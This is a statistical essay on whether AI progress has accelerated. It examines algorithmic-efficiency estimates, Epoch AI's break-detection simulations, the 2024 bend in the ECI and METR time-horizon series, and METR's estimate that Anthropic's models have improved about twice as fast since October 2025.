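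The direct comparisons took models with similar scores and fitted a line through those that needed less computing power than any before them. This method comes closest to the original definition of efficiency, but its estimates vary the most. The ten capability bands tested held between 6 and 12 models each, and two neighbouring bands gave gains of 3-fold and 400-fold a year. Much of this variation comes from release dates that fall close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which would be a 244 million-fold gain if it continued for a year. Estimates in the 2024 language study also varied, though less, with doubling times of 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months for three different target models.

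Across families alone, the estimates range from 2.0 to 4.3 doublings per year. That spread is wider than the smallest acceleration the AlexNet-type series could detect, from 0.75 to 1.55 doublings per year. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for a break in the capability scores but not in these efficiency estimates.

### Running a break test on estimated efficiency

An analyst could still calculate b for every model, convert it to doublings and apply a sup-F test. The usual thresholds would be wrong, because they are valid only if the efficiency values are measurements with independent errors.

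Some of the errors come from estimates of training compute, which Cunningham and colleagues note are uncertain for models since 2024. This noise is therefore greatest at the recent end of the series, where a test has the least power. If analysts overlook a new stage of training in all recent models, they underestimate the compute of all of them, and the series shows a gain in efficiency that never happened.

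Models from the same paper also have similar errors. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues kept at most three models per paper. In a separate check, they estimated a correlation of about 0.45 between the errors of models from one paper. With that correlation, three models from one paper provide only as much information about the trend as 1.6 independent ones.

Another kind of error comes from parameters that all the points share, such as k, which affects every value of b. If b rises by 0.3 a year, efficiency doubles 2.2 times a year with LLaMA 2's k of 0.20, and 3.6 times with LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12. If computing power grows steadily, an error in k can shift the whole estimated trend without creating a break. But if the growth rate of computing power changes, the same error creates a break. For example, if the true k is 0.12, the analyst uses the average of 0.168, and the computing power of training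 runs goes from growing fourfold a year to growing sixteenfold, the analyst subtracts too much for each increase in computing power. Efficiency growth then appears to slow by about 0.6 doublings per year, although the algorithms are improving as steadily as before. If the analyst's k is too low, efficiency growth appears to accelerate instead.

Estimating k from all models together does not solve this, because computing power rises over time. If the correlation between the two is 0.9, the standard error of the time trend is 2.3 times what it would be with no correlation. Estimating k within model families avoids the problem. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the same approach with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. However, a few models from two or three developers may not represent the rest of the field.

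Developers also choose how much computing power to use after seeing how well their algorithms work, which can bias the estimates even in a very large sample. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines this problem for the amount of training data in the language study. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the estimated effect of data includes part of the algorithms' effect, and the regression understates progress. If better algorithms let developers use less data, the regression overstates progress. In experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, the exponent for data is around 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the language study. Taken at face value, this would mean that the study overstates progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other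 reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of model sizes in their data.

Whitfill also simulated the bias, using the study's actual dates and data sizes and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data size and the unobserved quality of the algorithms was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much algorithm quality varies between developers, but a change in the correlation could be another source of false breaks. If the leading developers once had both the best algorithms and the most data, and later began to use better algorithms as a substitute for data, the estimated rate could rise several-fold while the true rate stayed the same.

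A bootstrap can account for some of these errors if it repeats the whole analysis instead of only the last step. For each artificial sample, the analyst would resample models in groups, by paper or developer, refit the scaling law, recalculate every model's efficiency and search for the break again. To obtain a threshold, the analyst should simulate scores under a constant rate of algorithmic progress but keep the real models' dates and training compute. The simulated data then include any surge in spending, and the analyst can vary k or make the gains depend on scale to see how often the surge alone produces a break. Selection by developers is harder to include because nobody observes the quality of the algorithms separately from the results. Whitfill suggests experiments that randomly assign computing power or algorithms, or using an outside event that changed how much computing power developers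 had without affecting their algorithms.

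## Epoch's simulation of a sudden doubling in the pace of progress

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues simulated ten years of benchmark results to test how soon their method could detect a twofold acceleration in AI capabilities. It detected the acceleration within two to three months, but it also flagged one in an average of 38% of the series that had none.

### How the simulation creates its data

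The simulation uses the same capability scale as the paper's real data, on which GPT-5 is about 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. With the example values in the appendix, it works as follows:

1. The computer gives 600 models random release dates between 2020 and 2030.
2. Each model's capability lies on a line that rises at a constant rate until the start of 2027 and at a multiple of that rate afterwards.
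3. The computer adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 units.
4. Thirty benchmarks get difficulty values that also rise over time, with the same kind of noise, but they never accelerate.
5. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks. Its score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, along an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. The computer discards scores below 5% or above 95%.
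6. The analysis sees only the scores and release dates, and has to estimate the capabilities from them.

In some runs only a fraction of the models accelerate, as might happen if one or two companies pulled ahead.

The main text and the appendix describe somewhat different experiments:

| Setting | Main text | Appendix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the acceleration | 2, 4 and 8-fold | 2.5 and 5-fold |
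| Share of models in a narrow acceleration | 25% | 10% |
| Also varied | noise, from half to four times a baseline | models per year (40 to 120), benchmarks per year (2 to 10) |

The appendix also bases the trend on the measured pace of 0.55 units per year, but its example of 3.5 units in ten years works out to only 0.35 per year. The main text doesn't give its baseline noise in units, so 0.05 is likely but not certain. The printed equation for capabilities adds noise only before the break. This is probably a mistake in the equation, but if the program did the same, detection would be easier than it should be.

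### A threshold for the slope ratio

The detection rule fits a line with a single break, mainly to the frontier models, and places the break where the fit is best. It then divides the slope after the break by the slope before it, and flags an acceleration if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Ho and colleagues do not state the threshold for the simulations. For real data they used a threshold of 2, and the estimated ratio of 1.95 was just below it.

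This rule ignores how uncertain the ratio is. Suppose the pace is constant at 0.35 units per year, and an analyst compares the slope of the last two months with that of the preceding years. With 60 models a year and noise of 0.05, the difference has a standard error of 0.16 units per year, according to the formula used for the AlexNet-level series. Noise alone would make the pace appear to double about 2% of the time. With four times the noise, this would happen about 30% of the time. Searching for the best break date raises both percentages.

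A test with a controlled false positive rate, such as the bootstrap test that Jaffe and Sherburn used, would require a larger ratio for the noisier series, so that only 5% of constant series passed at either noise level.

Company safety policies also use slope ratios. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that one of Anthropic's thresholds is double the rate of progress expected without significant AI contributions to research. They propose a common rule for all companies, which a model would trigger if progress ran at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Five times the pace for three months and twice the pace for a year both add one extra year of progress.

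The proposed rule compares the scores of only two models, but its high threshold makes false alarms unlikely. With a trend of 16 points per year and a typical error of two points in each score, noise would have to produce a deviation of almost six standard errors to trigger the rule. The same threshold means that the rule would almost never detect a doubling. When Anterola and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was 2.7, well below the threshold of five but high enough to pass a threshold of two.

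### How long detection takes

When noise was at its baseline level and all models accelerated, the method of Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in the pace of progress after two to three months. After three months, a doubling from 0.35 to 0.7 units per year has raised capabilities only 0.09 units above the old trend, which is less than twice the noise in a single model. The method can still detect the change because about 15 models come out in that time.

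The earlier formula gives a similar answer. If an analyst knew the break date and could measure every model's capability directly, the test would reach 80% power after about 2.4 months.

Noise had the largest effect in the simulations. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The formula also gives about this figure, because soon after a break the standard error of the new slope is proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to the elapsed time to the power of 1.5. With eight times the noise, reaching the same standard error therefore takes 8^(2/3) = 4 times as long.

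Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter of them did. The formula predicts a difference of 37%. An acceleration limited to some models is fairly easy to detect because those models soon make up most of the frontier.

However, the size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time, which Ho and colleagues also found surprising. By the formula, a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long to detect as a doubling, and an eightfold one about a quarter as long. In the simulations, the fourfold acceleration took only slightly less time to detect than the doubling or the eightfold acceleration.

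One possible reason is that some early detections were false alarms, which would come equally soon whatever the size of the acceleration. Another is that the simulation discards scores above 95%, and rapidly improving models exceed that level more often because benchmark difficulty keeps rising at the old rate. The paper reports only detection times, not the share of accelerations detected by a given date, so readers cannot check either explanation or calculate the test's power.

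### What a flag is worth

In simulated series without an acceleration, the false positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. A footnote refers readers to the appendix for a detailed analysis of false positives, but the appendix contains none, so analysts can't look up the rate for a particular noise level.

The value of a flag depends on how much more often the method flags real accelerations than constant series. With perfect power, it would flag 100% of real accelerations and 38% of constant series, so a flag would multiply the odds of a real acceleration by 1/0.38, or about 2.6. The table shows the chance of a real acceleration after a flag, assuming perfect power. The last column is for a conventional 5% test.

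| Chance before the flag | 54% false positives | 38% | 14% | 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 17% | 23% | 44% | 69% |
| 25% | 38% | 47% | 70% | 87% |
| 50% | 65% | 72% | 88% | 95% |

Someone who thought an acceleration unlikely, at 10%, should still consider it unlikely after a flag from the average version of this method.

Lower power makes a flag even weaker evidence of an acceleration. With 80% power and 38% false positives, a flag multiplies the odds of an acceleration by 2.1. Power could be lower still if the simulations also used a threshold of two, because when the pace exactly doubles, the estimated ratio will be above two only about half the time, even with years of data. At 50% power, a flag multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

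Anyone using the method to watch for an acceleration would also run it repeatedly. If each of four quarterly checks had an independent 38% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be 85%. The real figure would be lower, because successive checks share most of their data. For the same reason, a second flag a few months after the first adds little evidence.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and describe the method as "fairly *ad hoc*". They recommend it as a monitoring tool whose flags should be followed up with further investigation and other evidence. They also suggest borrowing methods from sequential testing, which control the false positive rate when analysts check the data repeatedly. Epoch AI omits these caveats from a summary for general readers, where it says that the simulations could "reliably detect" a twofold speedup within two to three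 months and does not mention the false positives.

### How the simulated data compare with real series

The simulation has a realistic amount of data, but too much of it is at the frontier. Ho and colleagues' real data has 1,324 scores for 179 models, almost all from 2023 to late 2025. That is roughly 60 models a year with 7.4 scores each, close to the simulation's average of 7.5 benchmarks per model. But because the simulated models all lie close to a single trend, about one in five would beat every earlier model with the appendix's example values, giving around 11 frontier models a year.

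Real releases include many small, cheap models far below the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released over four years, of which only 17 were frontier points. The frontier has moved more often since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A later Epoch AI series contains 13 record-setting reasoning models in the 21 months to June 2026, or about seven a year. In the same series, no model beat GPT-4 for almost a year after its release in March 2023. If the pace had doubled shortly after that release, a method that relies on frontier models would have had no new data for months. With fewer frontier points, detection would therefore take longer than in the simulation.

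The noise is harder to compare. In the simulation, each model's noise equals 1.7 months of progress. The 17 frontier points scatter around Epoch AI's fitted line by about 3.3 points on the ECI, or nearly five months of progress at the pace before 2024. The 13 newer points scatter around a straight line by only 1.2 points, or about one month of progress at their faster pace. That is less scatter than in the simulation, but records always scatter less than the models they come from, because a record can never be lower than the previous one.

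Based on these numbers and the formula, it would take about four months to detect a doubling in real frontier data with 80% power if the newer series is the baseline, and about a year and a half with the noise and spacing of the older series. These rough estimates are optimistic because they assume a known break date and independent errors.

The simulation draws noise independently for each model, which is probably its least realistic assumption. Ten of the 13 record-setting reasoning models come from OpenAI, and some are versions of the same system, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The resulting serial correlation raises the false positive rate.

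The capability estimates can share errors too. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the newest models extend about three points in each direction, a standard deviation of almost two points. If these errors were independent, the newer points should scatter by more than 1.2 points, so the errors of neighbouring models are probably correlated. The ECI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an error in how the benchmarks set the scale above 150 would affect all the latest models and could bend the trend by itself. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the index moved to a Bayesian model in November 2026, partly to give better-justified uncertainty estimates.

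The simulation includes some shared error, because it estimates capabilities from benchmark scores. But it generates those scores with the same kind of S-shaped curve it later fits to them, and it assigns benchmarks at random. Real models have uneven abilities that a single number cannot fully describe. Developers can also optimise for particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI notes in its ECI FAQ. If this became more common, scores could rise faster without a matching gain in general ability, and the method would falsely detect an acceleration.

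Finally, every simulated acceleration is sudden, but Epoch AI notes in its summary that real ones might be more continuous. A gradual acceleration would take longer to detect, since the slope changes little in the first months, and the estimated break date would have no clear meaning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead compares eight curves, including some that steepen smoothly, by how well they predict later scores. This removes the arbitrary threshold for the slope ratio. But Epoch AI calls its method for judging which curves are close to the best an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test, so it has no known false positive rate either.

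## The 2024 acceleration in frontier capability scores

In 2024, the best AI models began to gain points on the ECI almost twice as fast as before. At about the same time, progress sped up on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks a model can complete. Several analysts have searched both series for a break, and they broadly agree on its size but not its date.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

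The ECI relies on the same S-shaped curve as the simulation by Ho and colleagues:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting finds the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all the published scores. It does not use release dates, so it does not assume any trend over time.

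Only the difference between C and D matters, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. The ECI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Their capabilities on the original scale are 1.81 and 2.65, so one original unit is about 24 ECI points.

### The break found in 2025

Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with one break to the frontier models. Capabilities rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards (about 8 and 16 ECI points). The ratio of 1.95 was just below their twofold threshold, so by their rule they had not detected an acceleration, even though the same kind of rule often produced false alarms in their simulations.

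Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on the ECI itself, using models released from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two lines that meet at a break date, tried 5,000 dates, and found the best fit with a break on 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The later rate was 1.85 times the earlier one, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

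The model with a break had a lower BIC than the model without one, 47.0 against 50.4. It also had the lower BIC in about 80% of 2,000 resampled datasets. This resampling shows how much the result depends on individual AI models, but not how often a series with a constant pace would produce an equally large bend by chance.

A sup-F test comes closer to answering that question. Refitting the 17 published frontier scores gives an RSS of 237 for a single line and 138 for two joined lines, so F is 10.0. Andrews's thresholds for one parameter are 8.68 if the search leaves out 15% of the data at each end and 9.71 if it leaves out 5%. Epoch left out 10%, which puts the threshold between those values, so the break is narrowly significant. But the thresholds assume a long series with independent errors, and serial correlation could easily inflate F enough to explain the result. Even with independent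 errors, a real change of this size would pass the threshold only a little more than half the time.

The early data are especially thin. Only six frontier models precede the break, and four of them came out within 14 weeks, between December 2021 and March 2022. Epoch advises caution with estimates from before 2023. The 90% interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, one of those four models, is 33 points wide, equal to four years of progress at the pace before the break.

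METR's series begins earlier and tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and thought the trend might have accelerated in 2024. Epoch's break analysis found that the horizon's growth accelerated by 40% in October 2024. After METR updated its tasks, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. That is twice the original pace, although the post warns that the choice of tasks could explain the increase.

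### Eight curves and four metrics

A test for a single break cannot show whether progress changed pace suddenly or had been speeding up gradually. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore compared eight curves by how well they predicted later results:

| Curve | Assumption about progress |
| --- | --- |
| Global linear | One constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
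| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break, chosen by BIC |
| Log-augmented linear | Slow, gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Pace rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | Scores become infinite at a finite date |

Epoch fitted these curves to four metrics. The first was the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to extend the data back to March 2022. The second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the time horizon grows at a steady exponential rate. Epoch built the third from several mathematics benchmarks and the fourth from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The equations for these two are much like the ECI's, but they use results on individual questions instead of whole benchmarks.

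It also prepared each dataset in four ways, in case the result depended on which models counted:

- Models that set a record when they came out.
- Main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- The best score so far on each day, which stays flat between records.
- The same daily series with straight lines between records, so that frequent small releases do not look like faster progress.

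Epoch judged the curves by expanding-window validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then added the next data point, refitted the curves and repeated this to the end of the series. Epoch had chosen in advance to use the average error over the next six months as its main criterion. A curve with many parameters gains nothing here from fitting the noise in old data, because that noise does not help predict new scores.

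Three of the four metrics accelerated relative to a straight line from 2023 onwards, and the main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data. Across these three metrics, fitting separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so the best description combines a level shift with a slope break. However, Epoch chose this split after the reasoning models had done well, which gives it an advantage over curves that don't use that knowledge.

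Several other accelerating curves did almost as well. Epoch left out single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, and checked whether the ranking changed. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best performers. For each metric, these curves varied too much to determine a precise growth rate. Their predictions also differ greatly, since a split into two lines implies a steady pace from now on, while a hyperbolic curve implies ever faster progress.

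A single straight line predicted WeirdML scores best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about one year of data from before the reasoning models, compared with two and a half years for the ECI. According to the formula used for the AlexNet-level series, the shorter period roughly doubles the smallest detectable change if noise and the number of models per year are the same. The failure to detect an acceleration is therefore weak evidence that progress on WeirdML was steady.

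The other three metrics mostly measure programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### The trend since September 2024

With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI stopped estimating a break date and fitted separate lines to 13 record-setting reasoning models and ten record-setting non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the line for non-reasoning models by 6. Epoch AI counted every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from a short list of exceptions, and every later model as a reasoning model.

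The new pace is close to the 15.5 points a year that Epoch had estimated with data up to December 2025. If the acceleration had been a one-off jump, progress should have returned to the old pace afterwards, but the records from September 2024 to June 2026 stayed close to the faster line. This also makes the most extreme accelerating curves less plausible, at least for that period.

The newest scores are higher than the line predicts. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, had scored a record 174. The September line predicts about 168 for that date, so the model was six points, or about five months, ahead of the trend. In mid-August, the best score was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, two points below the line.

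A score of 174 is at the upper edge of Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next frontier model. The interval is much wider than the scatter of earlier records around the line because it also includes uncertainty in the scores. Epoch also changed the statistical model behind the ECI in November, so the new score and the September line may not be on exactly the same scale. The gain since June corresponds to 27 points a year, but this rate depends mostly on the latest score.

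GPT-6.2 Astra also reached the top of the index that month. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. A second high score makes an error in evaluating a single model a less likely explanation, but it would not reveal a problem with the scale itself.

### Why the break seems to come before reasoning models

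OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Several estimates put the acceleration months earlier:

| Series and analysis | Break date | Change of pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability scores, Ho and colleagues | April 2024 | 1.95 times |
| ECI up to December 2025, Epoch AI | 8 April 2024 | 1.85 times |
| METR's time horizon, Epoch AI | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
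| METR's time horizon, LessWrong post | February or March 2024 | not given |
| ECI up to September 2026, Epoch AI | September 2024, set by model type | 6 to 14 points a year |

The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* repeatedly left out a fifth of the models and searched for the break again. The middle 90% of the resulting dates ran from the start of 2023 to mid-May 2024, with a median in late April 2024. Epoch used the same measure and put the break half a year after that median, so the estimated date depends heavily on the choice of models and the fitting method.

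Epoch's 90% interval for the date of the break in the ECI runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending 24 days before o1-preview came out. But a break on 12 September, the release date, fits the same scores almost as well. Moving the break there from 8 April raises the residual sum of squares from 138 to 159, an increase of about 2.1 times the estimated noise variance. By the usual large-sample rule, rejecting the September date at the 5% level would require an increase of about 3.8 times the variance.

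Requiring the two lines to meet can also make the estimated date too early. If scores jump and then rise faster, two joined lines cannot reproduce the jump, so the best fit may start the faster line before the jump happened. Epoch's two lines from September 2026 show how large this effect could be. The reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other on the day the first reasoning models came out, and the lines meet seven months earlier, in early February 2024, if they are extended backwards. An April 2024 break in a joined fit is therefore compatible with a sudden change in September 2024.

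However, non-reasoning models also seem to have sped up. A line fitted to the nine that set records from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later rises by 11 points a year, which is closer to the 14 points a year for reasoning models than to Epoch's estimate of 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch's estimate is lower because it includes GPT-4, which came out almost a year before Claude 3 Opus and scored only 0.3 points less.

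The slow period may be partly due to GPT-4 being unusually good for its date, so that other developers needed a year to catch up. But progress seems slow even without GPT-4, because Claude 3 Opus was only 8 points above GPT-3.5, which dates from March 2022. This comparison is uncertain too, because the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 is 18 points wide.

Reinforcement learning may have improved models before developers released any that reasoned step by step. Readers of the LessWrong post suggested that this happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024 and was unusually good at programming. Better training data is another possible cause. The scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and the range of plausible dates for the acceleration is consistent with all of them.

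### Bends created by the measuring scale

Steady progress can look like an acceleration if the scale stretches or shrinks differences in one part of its range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this possibility with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relation from the data, and found that tasks that take a person between about 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI systems.

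Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. The leading models were in the flat range from GPT-4's release until late 2024. In the version of METR's data that Epoch published with its break analysis, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5 minutes in March 2023, o1-preview had 22 minutes in September 2024, and o1 had 39 minutes in December 2024, which put it above the flat range.

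This flat range does not explain why progress seemed to speed up afterwards. A small improvement in ability within the range produces a large increase in the time horizon, so the scale would exaggerate progress before late 2024 and hide part of a later acceleration. The distortion in METR's published chart also seems small. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability directly from its successes and failures, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's published time horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's curve may therefore measure ability well even where it measures the time horizon poorly. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

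*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) raises an objection that applies to both indices. Benchmark developers want to distinguish the current leading models, so they change the tests as the models change. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. These suited the strengths of the new models, and on average their scores changed about 1.5 times as much for a given difference in ability as scores on older benchmarks did.

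METR's measure could contain a similar change. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists three sources of tasks: SWAA (short software tasks), HCAST (longer software tasks) and RE-Bench (machine learning research). Long tasks can magnify small differences between models. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% adds five percentage points on a one-step task, but on a task with ten steps that must all succeed, it raises the overall success rate from 35% to 60%. Lewis finds that total scores on METR's tasks begin to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where models have finished the SWAA tasks and begin to make progress on HCAST. Scores could accelerate in this way even if ability improved at a constant rate.

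WeirdML fits this explanation because it is a single benchmark that distinguishes less sharply between models, and it showed no acceleration. The mathematics index may also fit, since its benchmarks differ less in steepness and its bend looked smaller to Lewis. But the WeirdML series is so short that it would probably have shown no acceleration in any case, and Lewis calls the evidence "far from conclusive".

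The ECI's equation partly corrects for this problem, since each benchmark has its own steepness, α. The correction may be too small because the fit pulls α towards zero to keep the values stable. Without this pull, according to Lewis, the newer benchmarks were about twice as steep as the older ones, compared with 1.5 times in the usual fit. If the larger figure is right, the index overstates recent progress relative to earlier progress by about a third, and Epoch's slope ratio of 1.85 would fall to roughly 1.4. The remaining acceleration could still be an artefact, because the equation also assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve apart from its position and steepness.

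Rankings are less sensitive to this assumption, because stretching a scale cannot change the order of the models on it. In Epoch's data from September 2026, o1 (December 2024) scored 142.7, higher than every non-reasoning model, including GPT-4.5, which came out two months later and scored 137.6. The jump at the start of the reasoning era is therefore more certain than the change in slope. The ranking could still change with other benchmarks if the newer tests favour what reasoning models do best.

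### What the agreement between metrics supports

The ECI and METR's time horizon are less independent than two separate experiments would be. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. With their conversion formula, the slopes of 0.352 and 0.689 units a year correspond to time horizon doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months. These are close to the estimates for METR's own series, which were originally seven months and later 3.5 months. A break in one index should therefore usually appear in the other.

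Both indices also include many of the same models. If one developer releases an unusually good model a few months early, both frontiers move, and a search for a break may find the same bend in each. The agreement between the indices makes it less likely that the bend comes from an error in only one of them, such as a faulty benchmark in the ECI or a wrong estimate of how long METR's tasks take people, but it is little evidence against errors they share.

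The combined evidence suggests that frontier capabilities in mathematics and programming began improving about 1.4 to 3 times as fast sometime in 2024. The faster pace has lasted through almost two years of new records, so a lucky run of models is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear whether capabilities in other fields also accelerated, and the series cannot show whether a particular company sped up.

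The cause is also uncertain. Epoch notes that within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models produce long chains of reasoning, and using more computing power for each answer. Using more computing power per answer can raise a model's score without any improvement in algorithmic efficiency, which is measured only by the computing power used in training.

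## The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic after October 2025

Anthropic has its own capability series, the AECI, a version of the ECI that includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models. In November 2026, the independent evaluation group METR used it to estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR tentatively attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, based largely on evidence that is not public.

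### The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic used the AECI in its system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combined these results with Epoch AI's public data, but the two datasets share few models and benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

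To check for an acceleration, Anthropic split the series at an earlier model, fitted a line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It reported this slope ratio for three splits, with slopes in AECI points per year. The last column shows the calculated effect of a one-off jump.

| Split at | Months before Mythos Preview | Earlier slope | Later slope | Slope ratio | Ratio from a jump alone |
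| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 3.2 |

The slope before the split hardly depends on where the split is placed, but the slope after it more than doubles when the split moves from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, because it then reflects only two months of progress. If Mythos Preview's score were two points too high, a line from Opus 4.6 would be about 12 points per year too steep, and a line from Opus 4.5 about five. A two-point error is plausible because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well.

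The jump in the last column is 5.8 points. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview was that far above the line Anthropic fitted through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. If progress had continued at its old pace and Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points better than expected, a line from the split model to Mythos Preview would give the ratios shown, which are similar to the reported ones. A slope ratio of two in April 2026 was therefore compatible with both a doubling of the pace and a single unusually good model.

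### METR's estimate

Six months later, more models were available to work with. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equal to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team reviewed figures on computing power and headcount, staff survey answers, and benchmark results, including some for models that Anthropic had not released. The team also held about 15 interviews but did not try out the unreleased models.

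The main results, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), compare the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
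| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a computer or an examiner can grade the result, and METR is uncertain how far it extends to open-ended work. AP (2026) summarised the finding more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The formula used for the AlexNet-level series can roughly indicate whether such data could reveal a change of this size. The faster trend in METR's chart rises by about 29 AECI points a year, so the earlier one rose by about 15. Assuming 15 models are spread evenly over the 31 months and each deviates from the trend by about two points, the smallest detectable acceleration is about 1.5-fold if the analyst knows the break date and the errors are independent. It is 1.7-fold if the analyst has to search for the date, and 1.9-fold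 if the date is known but neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5. The measured ratio is comfortably detectable under the best assumptions, but only just detectable if successive Claude models share errors, which they probably do.

As in a sup-F test, the interval around the ratio will be too narrow if an analyst picks October 2025 because the scores seem to bend there.

### What the 95% interval leaves out

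*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The interval shows roughly how much the ratio would vary if the benchmarks had happened to rate the same models slightly higher or lower. It does not cover uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale.

METR found the range of 1.1 to 2.9 by changing such assumptions, in particular how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. These assumptions matter most for the newest models because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. On a 200-question test modeled with the ECI's S-shaped curve, going from 194 correct answers to 197 requires the same gain in capability as going from 100 to 134. Near the top, the estimated gain therefore depends heavily on the exact shape of the curve, which few results are available to check.

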